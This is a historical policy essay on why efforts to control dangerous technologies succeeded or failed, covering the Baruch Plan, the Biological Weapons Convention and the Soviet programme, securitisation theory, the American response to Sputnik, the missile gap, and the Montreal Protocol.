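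The UN commission adopted the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. The vote achieved nothing, because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union. Debate continued into 1948.

The 1946 talks probably did not fail mainly because of the veto, though it got much of the attention. If the Soviet Union had seized the nuclear plants on its territory, the only serious punishment would have been war, and a different voting rule would not have made war with a great power much easier. Even without Baruch's additions, the plan would have required foreign access to Soviet territory, and Stalin was already set on building a bomb. Papers from Stalin's files, published by the Wilson Center, mostly concern the last three months of the talks. According to the UMD Digital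 Archive, they show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

### Why the United States gave up biological weapons

In 1969 the United States had stocks of anthrax and several other biological agents from a programme it had started during the Second World War. The pressure to review the programme came largely from concern about chemical weapons. In March 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an Army test site in Utah after a nerve gas trial, and the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam was drawing criticism abroad. Congress held hearings, and in 1969 President Richard Nixon's administration began the first full review of chemical and biological weapons in many years.

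Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969 and ordered the stocks destroyed, keeping only defensive research. He said publicly that the weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics.

The reasons that mattered inside the government were more practical. Biological weapons acted slowly, depended on the weather and could infect the side that used them, so military planners had little use for them. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled asking him whether the country should keep a few germs as a deterrent. Nixon replied that it would never use them and would respond to a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, also argued that American research was showing poorer countries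 how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States had the most to lose from that because it had a huge nuclear lead over those countries.

Britain had already proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons. The Soviet Union at first insisted on dealing with chemical weapons at the same time, but dropped this demand in March 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975.

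Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. They must also give up any weapons or equipment designed to deliver such agents, and must not help anyone else to obtain them. Because the ban depends on purpose, a laboratory may lawfully grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to make a weapon.

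### Why nobody checks

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union had long refused inspections on its territory, and the United States did not insist on them because it had already given up its own biological weapons and thought a country that cheated would gain little.

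Inspection for biological weapons would also have been very difficult. In 1946 Barnard and colleagues could build their scheme around uranium, which is fairly rare and needs enormous plants to turn it into bomb material. Most dangerous pathogens, by contrast, occur in nature. A government can grow them in equipment that also makes vaccines, destroy the evidence and start again from a small sample. Every stage needed to make a weapon also has other uses, so an international authority could not simply take one over. Inspectors would have had to judge whether somebody was doing lawful work for an unlawful reason, which Barnard and colleagues had wanted to avoid.

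From 1995 to 2001 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a system of declarations and visits. President George W. Bush's administration rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American defensive research and company secrets. In 2006 the members created a support unit with a staff of three.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had biological weapons before 1972, but it expanded its programme most after signing the Biological Weapons Convention that year. In 1973 the government created Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for making medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat and the military both ran laboratories that developed weapons, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. They worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and tried to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics.

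Some Soviet officials seem to have believed that the American renunciation of biological weapons was a trick. American intelligence may have encouraged this belief, because it had used double agents to feed the Soviet Union false information about weapons research. Scientists also lobbied the leadership. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist who wanted money to help Soviet biology catch up with the West, persuaded the leadership that the new molecular biology could produce much better weapons.

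In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from the facility but could not prove it, and the biologist Matthew Meselson thought for years that the Soviet explanation was plausible. In 1992 he led a team to the city, and in 1994 they reported that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility.

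Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992 and ordered an end to it, but Russia never let foreign inspectors into its main military laboratories. Outside governments therefore learned the scale of the violation mainly from people who had worked in the programme.

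### Sears's theory

In a 2023 doctoral dissertation, the Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears offered an explanation for why governments treated these two dangers so differently. He used the concept of macrosecuritisation, in which an issue is treated as an emergency for all of humanity rather than for one state. No world body has the authority to declare such an emergency and act on it, so Sears argued that the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree.

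In his account, two narratives compete for their attention. Under "humanity securitisation", the technology itself is the threat, and the remedy is for everyone to accept limits. Under "national securitisation", the threat is a rival who might get the technology, and the remedy is to stay ahead. Macrosecuritisation fails when they fear the rival more than the technology.

Sears argued that the winning narrative depends on the stability of the balance of power, the influence and interests of the domestic groups promoting each narrative, and political leaders' own beliefs about the threat. He tested the theory on atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, on the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and on AI since 2014.

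The 1946 talks on international control of nuclear weapons took place after the war had destroyed the old balance of power, when nobody knew how far Soviet influence in Europe would extend. Scientists campaigned for international control, but they had much less influence than during the war, and many in Congress and the armed forces wanted to keep the American monopoly on the bomb. Truman refused to disarm without guarantees, and Stalin wanted his own bomb.

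The American proposal is harder to assign to one narrative. Baruch told the delegates that they were choosing between "World Peace or World Destruction", but in the same speech he proposed that the United States keep its bombs until it was satisfied with the controls. Barnard and colleagues likewise wrote that a good plan must leave the United States fairly secure if the plan failed. A government can sincerely fear for humanity and still refuse to move first, because it cannot check what its rival is doing. This lack of trust may explain the outcome without any contest between narratives.

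Biological weapons fit the theory less well. All three conditions did favour agreement around 1970: relations between the superpowers were improving and their nuclear forces were roughly equal, the American military was not very attached to the weapons, and Nixon saw little use for them. But Nixon concluded that the United States would be safer if nobody had biological weapons, and he gave up little by renouncing them. He did not put humanity ahead of national security. The largest difference between the nuclear and biological cases is the military value of the weapons, which the theory does not treat as a separate factor. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, builds on Sears but argues that efforts to protect humanity will succeed only when states see them as part of their own national security. The American decision of 1969 supports that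 view.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a more serious difficulty for securitisation theory. The treaty was a success if the test is whether the great powers reached a consensus, but the Soviet Union was breaking it within about a year of signing. The theory is about persuading an audience, and a secret programme has to persuade only a few officials.

The theory also risks circularity, because Sears defined macrosecuritisation failure partly by its result, as a case where states do not do enough to reduce the danger. A researcher who knows that a treaty failed can nearly always find earlier talk of national security, so the theory needs evidence of which narrative dominated before the outcome was known. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find the existing explanations unconvincing and ad hoc, and propose one based on how people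 think about time and the possible end of humanity.

### How the bomb became locked in

The failure in 1946 does not by itself explain why nuclear weapons still exist eighty years later. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), published in the *European Journal of International Relations*, extends Sears's argument and offers two reasons. *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, by the same author, summarises them for a general audience.

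One obstacle to international control is the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easiest to control before people agree on how dangerous it is, and by the time they agree, too much depends on it. In 1946 some scientists and politicians wanted international control or even a world government, but Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time the danger was widely accepted, states had organised their armies and alliances around the bomb. The political scientist Florian Rabitz describes a similar problem for technology in general, in which uncertainty and states' unequal capacities prevent strong agreements early on, and lock-in prevents them later.

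The other reason is that many people believe nuclear weapons make major wars rarer, though a war would be far worse if deterrence failed. Most of the benefit goes to people alive now, while much of the expected harm falls on later generations and other countries. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in a century is 63 per cent, but each leader will probably have left office before it happens and so has a reason to leave the problem to a successor. Surveys cited in the summary found that many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizeable chance of killing them, yet most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. They thought it was distant and that they could do nothing about it.

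The author concludes that humanity will eventually use the weapons if it keeps them. That follows only if the annual risk does not keep falling. If the risk began at 1 per cent and halved every decade, the total chance of a nuclear war would never exceed about 18 per cent, which is very high but far from certain. The author expects the same logic to apply to climate engineering, and possibly to AI.

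Age alone does not lock in a weapons programme. The American biological weapons programme was more than 25 years old when Nixon ended it, several times as old as the bomb was in 1946. But no alliance depended on the biological programme, and the armed forces had a weapon they much preferred.

### Who speaks for humanity

Sears wanted governments to treat the survival of humanity as a security matter in its own right. In *Existential security*, a reply to an earlier essay of his, Hobson and Corry (2023) warned that this could be dangerous. They argue that states developed security policy for use against enemies, often by suspending normal politics, and that applying it to the whole planet would not remove those habits. They expect "a global security elite", working within the existing hierarchy of states, to decide what humanity's interests are and which emergency measures they require. Governments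 have also justified wars and conquests in the name of humanity and civilisation.

Their essay is a warning, not a study of cases, but the Soviet Union made much the same complaint in 1946. The Baruch Plan would have created an authority in humanity's name, under a UN where the United States could usually count on a majority, and would have let the United States keep its bombs for an unspecified time. Barnard and colleagues had tried to address this by proposing an international staff and a balanced distribution of plants. The biological treaty avoided the problem by giving nobody the power to inspect, and Biopreparat was able to operate for sixteen years before Pasechnik defected.

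## The American response to Sputnik

By 1957, eleven years after the talks on international control of nuclear weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs and were developing rockets to carry them. On 4 October the Soviet Union used one of these rockets to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which was a harmless metal ball with a radio transmitter. Within a year the United States had a civilian space agency, a new military research agency, federal money for science teaching and a larger defence budget.

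### What the satellite showed

The R-7 rocket that launched Sputnik was also the first Soviet intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. The launch therefore proved that the Soviet Union had a powerful rocket that worked. Sputnik weighed 184 pounds, but Sputnik II, which followed on 3 November, weighed 1,121 pounds. Launching it took enough thrust to send a missile 5,000 miles.

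Besides thrust, however, a missile needs a warhead that can survive the heat of re-entry and come down near its target, while a satellite only has to stay up. According to *Eisenhower for Our Time*, Soviet guidance systems lagged behind American ones, and Soviet warheads were still too big for the missile's nose cone. The R-7 was so powerful partly because Soviet engineers could not yet make their equipment small and light. The launch also did not show how many missiles the Soviet Union had or planned to build.

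The United States was not far behind the Soviet Union, although it reached orbit second. In September 1956 the Army's Jupiter-C rocket had climbed 682 miles, high enough to release a satellite, but Wernher von Braun, who led the team, had orders not to put one in the nose cone. The Eisenhower administration had given the job to Vanguard, a separate Navy project with an entirely new rocket. That choice let American scientists share the data with other countries and left the missile programmes undisturbed. Four days after Sputnik, Deputy Secretary of Defense Donald Quarles told President Dwight Eisenhower that the Army could have launched a satellite at least a year earlier.

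Quarles also saw an advantage in the Soviet launch. No country had protested when Sputnik passed over its territory, which set a precedent for the spy satellites that the United States wanted to fly. According to NASA's history, the administration saw Sputnik more as a help in securing the right to fly over other countries than as a military threat.

### Who was alarmed

A year after Sputnik, the social psychologist Donald Michael argued that any trauma "occurred in Washington and not among the general public". His talk, summarised in International Affairs Seminars of Washington's *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958), compared the *New York Times*, which announced the satellite in a three-row headline, with the *Milwaukee Sentinel*, which ran a short article on page three. He said that most Americans had reacted more like the Milwaukee paper. Six months before the launch, half of them had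 never heard of an earth satellite. In an Opinion Research Corporation poll after the launch, 46 per cent thought the United States was at least level with the Soviet Union, 36 per cent thought it was behind but would catch up, and 13 per cent thought it had fallen dangerously behind. In Minnesota, 65 per cent believed that the United States could launch its own satellite within 30 days.

The pollster Claude Robinson found that 95 per cent of Americans knew about Sputnik but 40 per cent had dismissed it without serious thought. Asked why the country was behind in missiles, 69 per cent blamed science education and only 39 per cent thought Eisenhower had failed to lead. Eisenhower's approval had fallen from 79 per cent in January 1957 to 57 per cent in November, but Robinson concluded that Sputnik had not added to the fall.

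The press and politicians were much more excited. Wilkinson's *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears about the Militarization of Outer Space* reports that within 48 hours American newspapers had presented the satellite as evidence of Soviet missile superiority. Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, said the Soviet Union now had "the ultimate weapon". General Thomas Power, the head of the bomber force, warned an Air Force audience that the Soviet Union would attack as soon as it had enough missiles.

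Many of these people had something to gain. Senators Stuart Symington and Lyndon Johnson hoped to be the Democratic candidate for president in 1960, and the armed services were competing for missile money. Time magazine pointed out that Johnson had been calling for restraint in spending only that summer. The outcry in the American press may even have caused further alarm, because, according to Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race*, it persuaded the Soviet leadership to go ahead with Sputnik II.

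*Public opinion and external threats* (Payne, 1994) gives the public a larger role. Payne found that Eisenhower was much less worried than the public but changed many defence programmes to meet what he thought the public wanted. Eisenhower privately admitted that at least two-thirds of one spending supplement served to calm public fears rather than meet a real security need.

The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they look. Michael said that officials took their cue from the newspapers and overestimated how frightened people were. On 7 November, Eisenhower told the National Security Council of information that "fear had pervaded the population", and he could well have been responding to a public mood that the polls did not find. About half of the people in the Opinion Research poll thought the country was behind, so the public wasn't indifferent, but most of that half expected it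 to catch up. The claim that politicians, the press and the armed services did most to build the alarm is fairly well supported.

### The Gaither report

In April 1957, six months before Sputnik, Eisenhower appointed a panel under H. Rowan Gaither to study a proposal to spend $40 billion on shelters against nuclear attack. The panel went well beyond its brief and examined the whole of American nuclear defence. It delivered its secret report on 7 November, four days after the launch of Sputnik II.

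The Gaither panel believed that the Soviet Union had probably overtaken the United States in ICBM development. It warned that by 1959 a Soviet missile attack might be able to destroy most of the American bomber force on the ground. The panel's first priority was to protect and enlarge the forces that deterred an attack, partly by raising the planned initial number of American ICBMs from 80 to 600. These measures would have cost $19 billion over five years. Another $25 billion would have paid for air and missile defences and a national system of fallout shelters to protect civilians. In its most expensive year, the full programme would have added almost $12 billion to a defence budget of $38 billion.

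The panel described in detail the harm a Soviet attack could do, but the historian David Snead criticised it for failing to assess how likely the Soviet Union was to risk attacking. Eisenhower thought an attack unlikely as long as American bombers could destroy the Soviet Union in return.

He also resisted the plan for economic reasons. He believed that the country's security depended on its economy, and that very high military spending would bring government controls and turn the United States into a "garrison state". The first ICBMs ran on liquid fuel, which crews had to load just before launch, and he didn't want hundreds of them when better solid-fuel missiles were on the way. Government spending on missiles had already risen from $3 million in 1953 to $1.4 billion in 1957.

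*Eisenhower for Our Time* also credits his calm to photographs from the U-2, a spy plane that had been flying over the Soviet Union since 1956 and had found no sign that it was deploying ICBMs. This probably overstates what he could have known, because the U-2 had photographed only part of the country and American intelligence agencies were about to forecast a very large Soviet missile force. Eisenhower was right, but partly because he judged well what the evidence did not cover.

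Eisenhower refused to reveal the U-2 flights, although Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, advised him to tell the public about them. In 1957 this secrecy kept him from using his best argument against spending more, whereas secrecy during the Manhattan Project had kept Congress from blocking the money.

On 7 January 1958 Eisenhower asked Congress for $1.26 billion in emergency funds to speed up missile development, expand air defences and protect the bombers (N.Z. Press Association, *Eisenhower Asks For Funds For Missiles*). Sputnik, the Gaither report and pressure from Democrats together raised the defence budget by about $2 billion, less than the $3–5 billion a year the panel had wanted for its first priority alone.

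The United States paid to make a nuclear attack less likely, but not for the shelters meant to limit deaths if one came. The panel had found no other defence likely to save more lives for the same money. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 351st Meeting of the National Security Council*, the head of civil defence argued that $22.5 billion for shelters was reasonable when the country spent $40 billion a year on its armed forces. Eisenhower did not adopt the plan, and President John F. Kennedy later failed to get large sums for it from Congress, according to the foreword to the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976). Some strategists also opposed shelters because building them might suggest that the country was preparing to fight a nuclear war.

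### Old plans and new agencies

Eisenhower had promised an American satellite for December 1957. On 6 December, with the press watching, the Vanguard rocket exploded on the launch pad, and newspapers called it "Flopnik". By then the Army had permission to try, and its Jupiter-C rocket put Explorer, the first American satellite, into orbit on the night of 31 January 1958. The government had solved its most embarrassing problem, the lack of a satellite, within four months of Sputnik, mainly because the rocket already existed.

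The National Defense Education Act also began before Sputnik. Eisenhower had wanted federal money for school buildings, but amendments about racial desegregation had repeatedly complicated his bills. He and Marion Folsom, the secretary of health, education and welfare, had already decided to concentrate on mathematics and science when the satellite went up. On 27 January 1958 Eisenhower sent Congress a four-year plan costing $1.6 billion, which he justified on national security grounds. It included teacher training, graduate fellowships and 10,000 university scholarships a year. The House of Representatives replaced the scholarships with low-interest loans, which Eisenhower preferred anyway, and he signed the act on 2 September.

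This is close to Kingdon's policy window, since Folsom had a proposal ready when the issue gained attention. The difference is that he and Eisenhower also used it to head off larger proposals. Folsom called his plan "preferable to the many radical proposals" he expected in Congress.

Eisenhower was slower to accept a civilian space agency. He wanted to leave space to the Defense Department, because the main use of space for some years would be reconnaissance. When a Republican senator suggested sending a probe to the Moon to impress world opinion, he answered, "I don't think we have an enemy on the moon!" But several senators had their own bills, which would have put space programs under the Atomic Energy Commission or a new science department. Eisenhower had just made James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, his science adviser, and Killian persuaded him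 that a civilian agency would be better.

Killian's committee based the new space agency on the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a research body that Congress could enlarge and rename instead of starting from nothing. Eisenhower proposed the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) on 2 April 1958. Both houses passed the bill unanimously, he signed it on 29 July, and NASA opened in October.

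Killian's post was another quick adaptation. Isidor Rabi, the physicist who had argued with Fermi over the 10 per cent chance, suggested it to Eisenhower a few days after Sputnik, and the government moved an existing group of science advisers into the White House to support Killian. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the Defense Department set up early in 1958, was a bigger change. Rivalry between the Army, Navy and Air Force had caused duplication and, according to critics, delay, so the department put all military space work under ARPA.

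Science funding also continued to grow, having already been rising before Sputnik. *Federal Support for Research and Development* (Campbell, 2007) found that federal spending on research and development rose quickly through the 1950s and early 1960s and reached almost 2 per cent of GDP in 1964. Much of this money went to weapons and spacecraft rather than to basic science.

### The missile gap

American intelligence agencies now had to estimate how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would build. In December 1957 they judged that it could have 500 operational between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). Such estimates, compared with American plans, suggested that the Soviet Union would soon be well ahead. Politicians and journalists called this projected lead the "missile gap".

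| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM strength |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 missiles by mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers at that time |
| Later historical evidence | Four missiles |

Until 1960 the forecasts described what the Soviet Union could build rather than what it probably would. The agencies knew much about Soviet missile tests but little about production, and they reasoned that a lack of evidence for deployed missiles did not mean there were none. In a draft briefing from February 1961, the senior analyst Sherman Kent wrote that the agencies would have preferred to give no numbers at all. They gave them because the ICBM threat was too important to leave unquantified and defence planners needed figures.

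Each service's forecast also fitted its interests. The Air Force, which would operate most of the American ICBMs, expected the Soviets to have 200 missiles on launchers in mid-1961, while the CIA expected 150 and the Army and Navy expected 50, according to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the high estimates by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* quotes him telling his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

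Democrats used the missile gap to attack Eisenhower's record. The JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* quotes Kennedy blaming "penny-pinching budget cutbacks", among other failings, for losing the missile race. In October 1960, shortly before he won the presidential election, he said on television that the Soviet Union would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s.

Kennedy exaggerated the certainty of the missile gap, but he did not invent it. Day's *Of myths and missiles* shows that Allen Dulles briefed him on Soviet missiles in July, although Kennedy is often excused on the grounds that he had not seen the secret intelligence. When Kennedy asked how the United States compared, Dulles referred him to the Defense Department. The briefing would not necessarily have corrected him, because on election day the official forecast for mid-1961 was still close to 140–200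 Soviet launchers.

Satellite photographs settled the dispute over how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had. Corona, an American spy satellite, flew its first successful mission in August 1960, and later missions covered far more of the Soviet Union than the U-2 could. In September 1961, American intelligence agencies made a "sharp downward revision" to 10–25 launchers in a secret estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (U.S. State Department, 1961). They concluded that the Soviet Union had built only a few of its first, cumbersome ICBMs while it developed a better one. The Air Force dissented and still thought there had been about 50 launchers in mid-1961. Day writes that more photographs in late 1961 proved definitively that no missiles were hidden in the unexplored parts of Siberia.

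The United States had never had fewer ICBMs in service than the Soviet Union. Its first ICBM became operational in September 1959, four months before the first Soviet one went on duty. The correction did not stop the American build-up, and the Kennedy administration obtained more money for many of the nuclear weapons that the Gaither panel had wanted.

### Apollo and the agencies that lasted

Congress funded Apollo, the programme to land people on the Moon, in 1961, after the Soviet Union had followed Sputnik by putting the first human into space. Apollo cost $19.4 billion from 1960 to 1973, or about $98 billion in 2008 dollars, according to Stine. At its peak in 1966 it accounted for 2.2 per cent of federal spending, more than twice the Manhattan Project's highest share.

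NASA's budget peaked in 1966, three years before the first Moon landing in July 1969. It began to fall once NASA had paid for most of the rockets and spacecraft, and the landing did not reverse the decline. NASA received more than 4 per cent of federal spending in 1966, a little over 2 per cent in 1969 and about 1 per cent in 1975. The last astronauts left the Moon in December 1972. Total federal research spending also declined as a share of GDP after 1964, except during a military expansion in the 1980s.

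The agencies lasted much longer than the money. NASA still exists. So does ARPA, now called DARPA, although it lost most of its space work within a few years and moved on to other technology. The student loans from the Education Act continued under other names until 2017. But President Richard Nixon abolished the White House science committee in 1973, and Congress had to create a new science office three years later.

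### Danger and prestige

Comparing the American reactions to Sputnik and to an earlier Soviet missile test helps to separate fear of attack from hurt pride. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an ICBM. This was much more direct evidence of danger than a satellite, but Americans paid far less attention to it. Sputnik added some proof that the rocket worked, but the larger difference was that everybody could follow the satellite overhead and see that the Soviet Union had come first.

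The US government worried about prestige from the beginning. Within two weeks of the launch, the United States Information Agency's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957) reported that American standing abroad had suffered a severe blow. It also found that allies feared a shift in the military balance, and that the near-hysteria in the United States was making them more anxious. A 1959 assessment in NASA's historical collection concluded that the launch's most lasting effect on world opinion was to change how people saw Soviet power.

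The extra defence money of 1958 was mainly a response to the danger that Congress and the press described. Some of it met a real need, because bombers parked on unprotected airfields would have been vulnerable to even a modest missile force. But Eisenhower estimated that most of one supplement to the defence budget did nothing for security. Prestige was a much larger motive for NASA's civilian programme, especially Apollo, since landing on the Moon gave no protection against missiles. Apollo cost $19.4 billion, which was close to what the Gaither panel had requested for deterring a nuclear attack and not much less than the price of the shelters that Congress declined to fund.

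## Treaties after the ozone hole and Chernobyl

In the 1980s governments twice agreed on binding rules soon after an alarm. In September 1987, 28 months after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, they signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the layer. In 1986 they adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents, five months after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl. The protocol restrained a large industry, while the conventions mainly dealt with what governments should do after an accident.

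### Spray cans and the Vienna Convention

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and spray cans. They hardly break down in the lower atmosphere. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight splits them and releases chlorine. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen and is not used up in the reaction, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, cites a 1971 estimate that losing 1 per cent of the ozone would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year.

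Nobody had yet observed any ozone loss. An executive of DuPont, the American company that made the most CFCs, told a Senate panel that the hypothesis was "purely speculative", and the company asked Congress to wait two or three years for research. American consumers nevertheless cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs in all but essential sprays. This cost consumers very little. The European Community refused to follow. Benedick (2005), an American negotiator, recalled in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that he and his colleagues once came across an official Community instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer.

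In the early 1980s the scientific case weakened. The National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of ozone loss from 16 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent, and DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes. In 1982 members of the American delegation to international talks said that, knowing what they now knew, they would not have banned the sprays.

The talks continued anyway, under the United Nations Environment Programme. In March 1985 they produced the Vienna Convention, which provided for research and monitoring but set no limits on CFCs. The United States and its allies also won a last-minute resolution that set 1987 as the target for a binding protocol. European industry opposed it, according to *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), an essay that draws on Benedick's book about the talks. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* notes that the Vienna meeting was two months before the paper on the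 ozone hole came out.

### What the negotiators knew

The British paper reported that springtime ozone over Halley Bay in Antarctica was about 40 per cent lower than in the 1960s. The researchers had hesitated to publish such an implausible result. American and Japanese satellites had not alerted scientists to the loss because programmers had set the computers to reject readings so far below the predicted range. No model had forecast such a loss, and scientists disagreed about whether chlorine or some natural process was responsible.

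| Date | Diplomacy and industry | Science |
|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | Vienna Convention, with 1987 as the target for a protocol | No confirmed ozone loss |
| May 1985 | | British paper reports the Antarctic hole |
| September 1986 | American industry accepts international limits | Cause of the hole in dispute |
| December 1986 | Formal talks on limits begin | Cause still in dispute |
| 16 September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol | Research aircraft records strong evidence against chlorine |
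| March 1988 | DuPont announces that it will stop making CFCs | Expert panel blames CFCs and finds losses over the northern hemisphere |
| June 1990 | Governments agree to end CFC production by 2000 | |

Governments negotiated the first version of the treaty before scientists had explained the hole. Benedick, the chief American negotiator, said that during the talks most scientists regarded the hole as an anomaly. The models predicted no global ozone loss for at least twenty years at existing emissions, and the few measurements of ultraviolet light at ground level showed a decrease.

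Tuck (2017), the project scientist for the research flights over Antarctica, writes in *The Airborne Antarctic Ozone Experiment 30 years on* that the results had an "immediate impact" on the Montreal meeting. The flights began in August, and Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Chlorine Linked to Annual Depletion of Atmospheric Ozone* (1987) announced earlier, partial evidence six days before the signing, so delegates may well have heard that chlorine was the main suspect. But according to the US atmospheric agency NOAA, some of the most compelling data came from a flight on the day of the signing. The Press (1987), a New Zealand newspaper, was still reporting preliminary findings on 2 October, and said that the final ones would go into a later review of the treaty. The flights probably influenced that review much more than the original text.

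The hole still mattered politically. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) calls it a political trigger "even if it was not a scientific one", because the image of a hole in the sky frightened people in a way that a gradual decline in ozone could not. In 1987 the US Senate voted 80–2 to ask for a prompt cut of at least half. The talks would probably have taken place without the hole, since governments had already scheduled them, but they might have produced only the freeze on production that the Europeans wanted.

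### The American calculation

The United States first proposed a 95 per cent cut. Early in 1987 the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, and officials from several other departments tried to reverse that position. Benedick recalled opponents claiming that people could protect themselves with cowboy hats and sunglasses.

In May the Council of Economic Advisers, which had been sceptical of regulation, sent the White House a cost-benefit analysis, reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024). The Council estimated that a freeze followed by a 20 per cent cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths, with benefits about 100 times the costs, and that a further 30 per cent cut would prevent another 78,700 deaths. President Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 June that he didn't have the answers, but within a week he had overruled Hodel and approved every option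 that the State Department and the EPA supported. His reasons are not fully clear from the records, but Secretary of State George Shultz had lobbied hard for a strong treaty, and Reagan had undergone treatment for skin cancer in 1985.

The EPA made its own estimates for the United States, in billions of 1985 dollars:

| | Benefits | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| All countries follow the Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 |
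| Only the United States follows it | 1,373 | 21 |

The benefits are so large partly because the EPA counted deaths as far ahead as 2165 and used a low discount rate, which gives distant deaths more weight. Sunstein also presents a rough calculation for the whole world, which stops at 2060. Benefits there still far exceed costs, at about $1.1 trillion to $235 billion, but the ratio is about 5 to 1 rather than 170 to 1.

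Sunstein concludes that national self-interest drove American policy, since the United States would have gained even by acting alone. That fits the numbers, but the Council's analysis cannot have created the American position, because the State Department and the EPA were already calling for a 95 per cent cut in February 1987, three months before the analysis. It helped them to defend their position. Grundmann (2012), in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, also disputes Sunstein's view that cost-benefit analysis is the lesson of Montreal.

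### DuPont changes its position

In September 1986 an alliance of about 500 American companies that made or used CFCs accepted international limits, and DuPont then did the same. DuPont said publicly that current emissions posed no immediate hazard. But production was growing again, scientists could not name a safe rate of growth, and the company now thought it prudent to limit emissions worldwide. It expected that substitutes could be sold in volume in about five years if somebody provided incentives.

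Maxwell and Briscoe, who had help from DuPont officials, found strong commercial reasons for the company's change of position. The American spray-can ban had left the industry with too many factories, and the most common CFCs earned little. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and few competitors could make them, but customers would not buy them while CFCs were freely available, so only governments could create the market. A treaty would also bind DuPont's European rivals, and it looked likely to be milder than the domestic rules the company expected without one.

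DuPont also had scientific reasons to support limits on CFCs. In June 1986 two of its scientists began a review, which concluded that growing CFC production would significantly deplete ozone in almost every scenario. Because profit and evidence both favoured limits, the historical record can't show whether either alone would have been enough to win the company's support.

DuPont still resisted deep cuts after the treaty. In early March 1988 its chairman refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. Later that month an international group of scientists, the Ozone Trends Panel, reported that CFCs had caused the Antarctic hole and that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent. DuPont announced a complete phase-out three weeks after the refusal, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. Maxwell and Briscoe think that, after the 1986 decision,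 the company would have done so sooner or later. DuPont earned less from the change than it had hoped, because electronics companies switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions and Congress taxed windfall profits on CFCs.

### How the Montreal Protocol works

The 1987 Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to halve their production and use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and to freeze their production and use of halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Negotiators expected to change these limits. Expert panels regularly review the science and the available technology, and governments can then tighten the schedule or add chemicals. The list of controlled substances has grown from 8 to more than 90.

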